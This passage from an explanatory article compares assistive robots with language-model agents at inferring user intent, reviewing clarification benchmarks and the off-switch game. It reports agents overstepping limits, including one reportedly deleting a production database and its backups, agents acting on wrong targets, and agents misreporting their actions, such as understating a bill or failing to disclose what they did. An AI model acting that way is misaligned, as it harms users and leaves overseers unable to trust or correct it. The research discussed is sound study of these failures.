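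A robot arm can act without permission only within its reach, but a software agent can do whatever its accounts allow. Fowler gave Operator access to his credit cards without thinking about it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse case at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay in staging, but nothing in the instruction enforced that.

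Exceeding scope was also among the concerns when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. That persistence may also make an agent more likely to work around a limit, but neither report gives figures that would test this. OpenAI had said that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so progress on this measure can reverse from one model to the next.

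### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent has to notice a gap in a request before it can ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice such gaps, using 500 issues, or descriptions of problems to fix in real software projects. A language model removed detail from each issue, and a model playing the user answered questions using the full version. Each agent received either the full or the shortened issue at random. The neutral instructions said only that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest said that asking was critical to success.

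| Model | Missed gaps, neutral instructions | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong encouragement | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

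An agent missed a gap if it asked nothing about a shortened issue in its first three turns. Strong encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about almost every issue, whether or not anything was missing, and made Deepseek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 kept the rates of missed gaps and unnecessary questions both below 20 per cent.

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, and all six solved significantly more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its own success rate on the full issues, and Llama reached 54 per cent of its own. Asking therefore helps even models that are bad at detecting when to ask. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one.

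Newer models still differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing information at a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions, which could be too late if an earlier action was irreversible. The tasks come from *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who has the original instructions.

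*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday errands, such as returning a shirt, in simulated versions of nine apps. Each of the 516 tasks required the agent to ask which option the user meant, report that something was impossible, get approval, or do some combination of these. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6 per cent of tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8 per cent. Its success rate rose to 78.1 per cent when it received all the user's answers at the start, and fell to 12.8 per cent when the user refused to answer. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting information from the user and using it. Some agents asked a good question but forgot the original requirements once they had the answer.

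Designers can train agents to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models relying on prompts alone either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when the query is ambiguous.

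### Acting on the wrong reading

A robot arm can head for the tissues instead of the cup because the user's commands fit both objects and the arm acts anyway. Software agents fail in a similar way. Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without asking for approval at each step, and a program compared the system before and after to find what they had changed.

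When the instruction named a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that rate fell to 8.6 per cent, and the agent acted on a wrong target 75.1 per cent of the time. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings instead of asking which one the user meant.

The user of a robotic arm keeps steering it, so each further command is new evidence about the goal. A software agent may get one instruction and nothing more. It can look for clues in files or past orders, but if these fit two readings of the instruction equally well, working longer won't show which one the user meant.

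### Never considering the right reading

A robotic arm whose list of possible goals contains only a cup and tissues cannot represent that its user wants the sink. Language-model agents mostly do not have this limitation, because a model can represent almost any goal that someone can put into words. But an agent may still never generate the correct interpretation of a user's request.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on requests for 48 computer tasks, with parts of the requests missing or ambiguous, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to restrictions such as not opening protected files. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's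 average result on the full request.

| What the request lacked | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear restrictions (ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
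| Any stated restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

As the first row shows, agents almost always follow restrictions once someone states them, but stating them does not help an arm that has no model of the sink.

Huang, Li and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that nobody had told them about, so the zero in the last row measures how much a user has to spell out, not how often agents disobey. The 3.2 per cent is more worrying. Since no run in that row succeeded without an answer, it implies that agents asked a question in only about 4 per cent of runs. By the same arithmetic, they asked in roughly 30 per cent or more of runs when the goal was missing.

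Ji and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this difference. An agent that finds three old branches can tell what it needs to ask. If the user forgot to say that a folder is off limits, the folder may contain nothing that prompts the agent to ask. The check that Zurek and colleagues built for robot arms, which looks for behaviour that fits no known goal, would not help either, because the agent's reading fits the request well and the request contains no sign of the missing restriction.

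### Treating a guess as a fact

The powered leg that took its own high steps as evidence of stairs was using a history that included its own actions. Language-model agents also use such a history. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents in which the model receives, at each step, the user's goal, the latest observation and a history that includes all its earlier reasoning and actions. The model then produces reasoning, an action and scores for how uncertain it is. A guess at one step therefore becomes part of the input at the next.

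Suppose a user asks an agent to book lunch with Sam, and the user has two contacts called Sam and is equally likely to mean either. The agent writes "The user means Sam Lee" in its notes. When people write a line like this, it might be right 95 per cent of the time, because they usually know who is meant. If the agent trusts its own note as much as it would trust a person's, it will be 95 per cent confident at the next step, although the probability is still one half. If it then invited Sam Lee, it would treat the invitation as further evidence that the user meant Sam Lee.

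There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues list "hallucinated self-resolution" among the common errors in their tests. An agent making this error recognises that something is missing and makes it up instead of asking. They don't report how often it occurs, or whether agents become more confident in what they made up. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that agents rarely recover if they fail to ask early on. That would fit self-delusion, but it could also just be a habit of continuing without asking.

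Training may reduce the problem, since a model trained on the results of its own runs can learn how little weight its guesses deserve, as in the remedy Ortega and colleagues propose. An experimenter could test for the problem by changing "The user means Sam Lee" to "I am guessing that the user means Sam Lee" in the history and checking whether the agent becomes more likely to ask.

### Errors that success rates hide

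One recogniser for a powered leg can be more accurate than another and still make its wearer feel unstable more often. Scores for software agents can also miss important failures. In the AM-Bench experiments, a test that scored only task completion would have missed every violation of the restrictions. Agents completed slightly more tasks when the restrictions were unstated (77.5 per cent) than when they were stated (77.0 per cent).

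Ji and colleagues counted an *overstep* whenever an agent acted on a wrong target or did more than the task required. The table gives shares of all runs, including runs where the agent did nothing.

| Harness and model | Did the right thing and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
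| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most successes. Per 100 runs, it had 15.4 more successes than Claude Code but also 19.3 more oversteps. Claude Code is therefore the better choice if an average overstep does more than 0.8 times as much harm as a success does good. Deleting the wrong database would do far more harm than that. Many of Claude Code's other runs also ended in a question, which a user could have answered.

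Even the overstep rate counts a deleted test file and a deleted database equally. The harm from an error depends on what the agent is changing, just as it depended on the phase of the step in Huang's pilot with the powered knee. On tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a file, agents overstepped in 14 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of task. On tasks that worked through shared controls, such as the routing of live traffic, they overstepped in 60 to 77 per cent.

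### Assistance games and the value of deferring

An agent that considered the consequences of being wrong would have a reason to check with its user. Researchers study this reason with *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes these as games in which a person and an assistant act to earn the same reward, but the assistant doesn't know in advance what earns it and has to work this out partly from what the person does.

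*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), uses a very simple version to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If $U$ is the value of the action to the person, and the person always decides correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

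The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, since they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The right side is the best the robot can expect from deciding alone. So deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an agent is about to buy eggs. The purchase is worth 10 points if the user wants it and −20 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth 0.

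| Agent's belief that the user wants the eggs | Buy at once | Let the user decide, if they never err | Let the user decide, if they err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the agent puts the probability that the user wants the eggs at 0.8, buying at once is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still. If the user gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, asking stops being worthwhile once that probability passes about 0.95. The agent therefore has a reason to defer only because it is uncertain. An agent that puts the probability at 0.99 when it should be 0.5 will buy the eggs, expecting to gain 9.7 points but losing 5 on average.

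*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order. This advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about.

Suppose a user wants free-range eggs every week but orders the cheap ones by mistake one week in ten. An agent that always obeys is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that has learned the preference can correct the mistakes and be right every week. But if an agent's model includes only price, each order for free-range eggs looks like a mistake, so the agent keeps buying the cheap ones and is never right. More orders won't help, because no preference in its model would explain them. Milli and colleagues study how a robot could detect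 that its model is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

Assistance games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* tackles one set in a Minecraft-like building game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Its assistant plans ahead with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings when it helped. With so many goals in the set, any particular building is much less likely to be missing. But a user may want the assistant to stand back so that they can practise, and even a very long list of buildings would not include that goal.

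An assistant that knows the best way to do a task may still give bad advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a user who can take a safe option worth 0.5 or a risky one. The risky option leads to a second choice, worth 1 if the user chooses correctly and −1 otherwise. Alone, the user takes the safe option and gets 0.5. If they accept each suggestion with probability $\alpha$, and choose at random when they ignore the second one, an assistant that always suggests the best action gives them an average of

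$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$ this is 0.44, so the user would do better without help. At $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 0.69. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the assistant should recommend the safe option. A travel agent program faces the same choice when the cheapest itinerary works only if the user follows its advice again at a tight connection.

In simulations on a small grid with no human participants, Dieckow and Murena found that planning around the user's likely behaviour gave better and steadier results than suggesting the best action, especially when users rarely accepted suggestions. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept. The result matters most for agents that make proposals and let the user decide, such as a coding assistant whose edits a programmer reviews.

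### Agents with no explicit intent model

One could object that comparing these agents with robot arms is misleading. An arm that uses Jain and Argall's method stores a list of goals with a probability for each, and an engineer can read it. A language-model agent has no such list, so it may seem wrong to say that the agent misjudged its user's intent.

The objection doesn't affect the errors themselves. Ji and colleagues could tell that an agent had deleted the wrong branch without looking inside the model. Some assistive arms also lack an explicit estimate, because engineers trained them to go straight from observations to actions.

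If an agent doesn't report its belief, engineers can't apply remedies such as setting a threshold on that belief or using its entropy to decide how much control the agent gets. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* gets around this by having the agent state its uncertainty at every step. Engineers would still have to check these scores against how often the agent is right, because Du and colleagues' kitchen videos showed that a model's apparent confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy.

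In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes hardly affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would have spread to a shared or production system.

An agent that weighed costs as in the off-switch argument would behave differently. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the user wants eggs, and the user errs 10 per cent of the time. If an unwanted purchase costs 20 points, the agent buys the eggs without asking. If the cost is 200, it asks, because asking is worth 8.7 points and buying is worth 7.9. The agents in these tests used fairly small models, and larger ones might respond more to the stakes. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will become more careful by itself when it moves from a test system to a live one.

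### What users can feel, undo and say

People wearing an exoskeleton can feel even a tiny timing error at once, without relying on the device to report it. Users of software agents often depend on the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. Fowler learned of Operator's egg purchase minutes later, from his bank card, and Operator understated the bill by nearly $12. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, according to NDTV Profit.

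A wearer can also compensate with their own body, as the walkers in Wu and colleagues' study did when the exoskeleton missed a push. A user can't do the same for an email that an agent has already sent. However, software allows protections that a prosthetic knee doesn't, because the knee can't test a stair step before the wearer puts weight on it. An agent can prepare an order without placing it, work on a copy of the files or keep a backup somewhere it has no permission to delete.

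Software agents' largest advantage is that they can ask in words and wait for an answer. An agent that asks "Which of these two shirts do you want to return?" settles the matter in one exchange, and the user can reply that they meant neither. An agent can also avoid questions it could answer for itself. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked about four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed six to learn about as much. An agent that knows its user's history may need even fewer.

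But more questions mean more work for the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on requests with missing details, reports that adding a clarification step raised the success rate but also led to more unnecessary questions. Users may eventually stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that people using Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. The rate is surely high in part because most of the requests are reasonable, but Anthropic saw enough approval fatigue to build a mode that asks less often.
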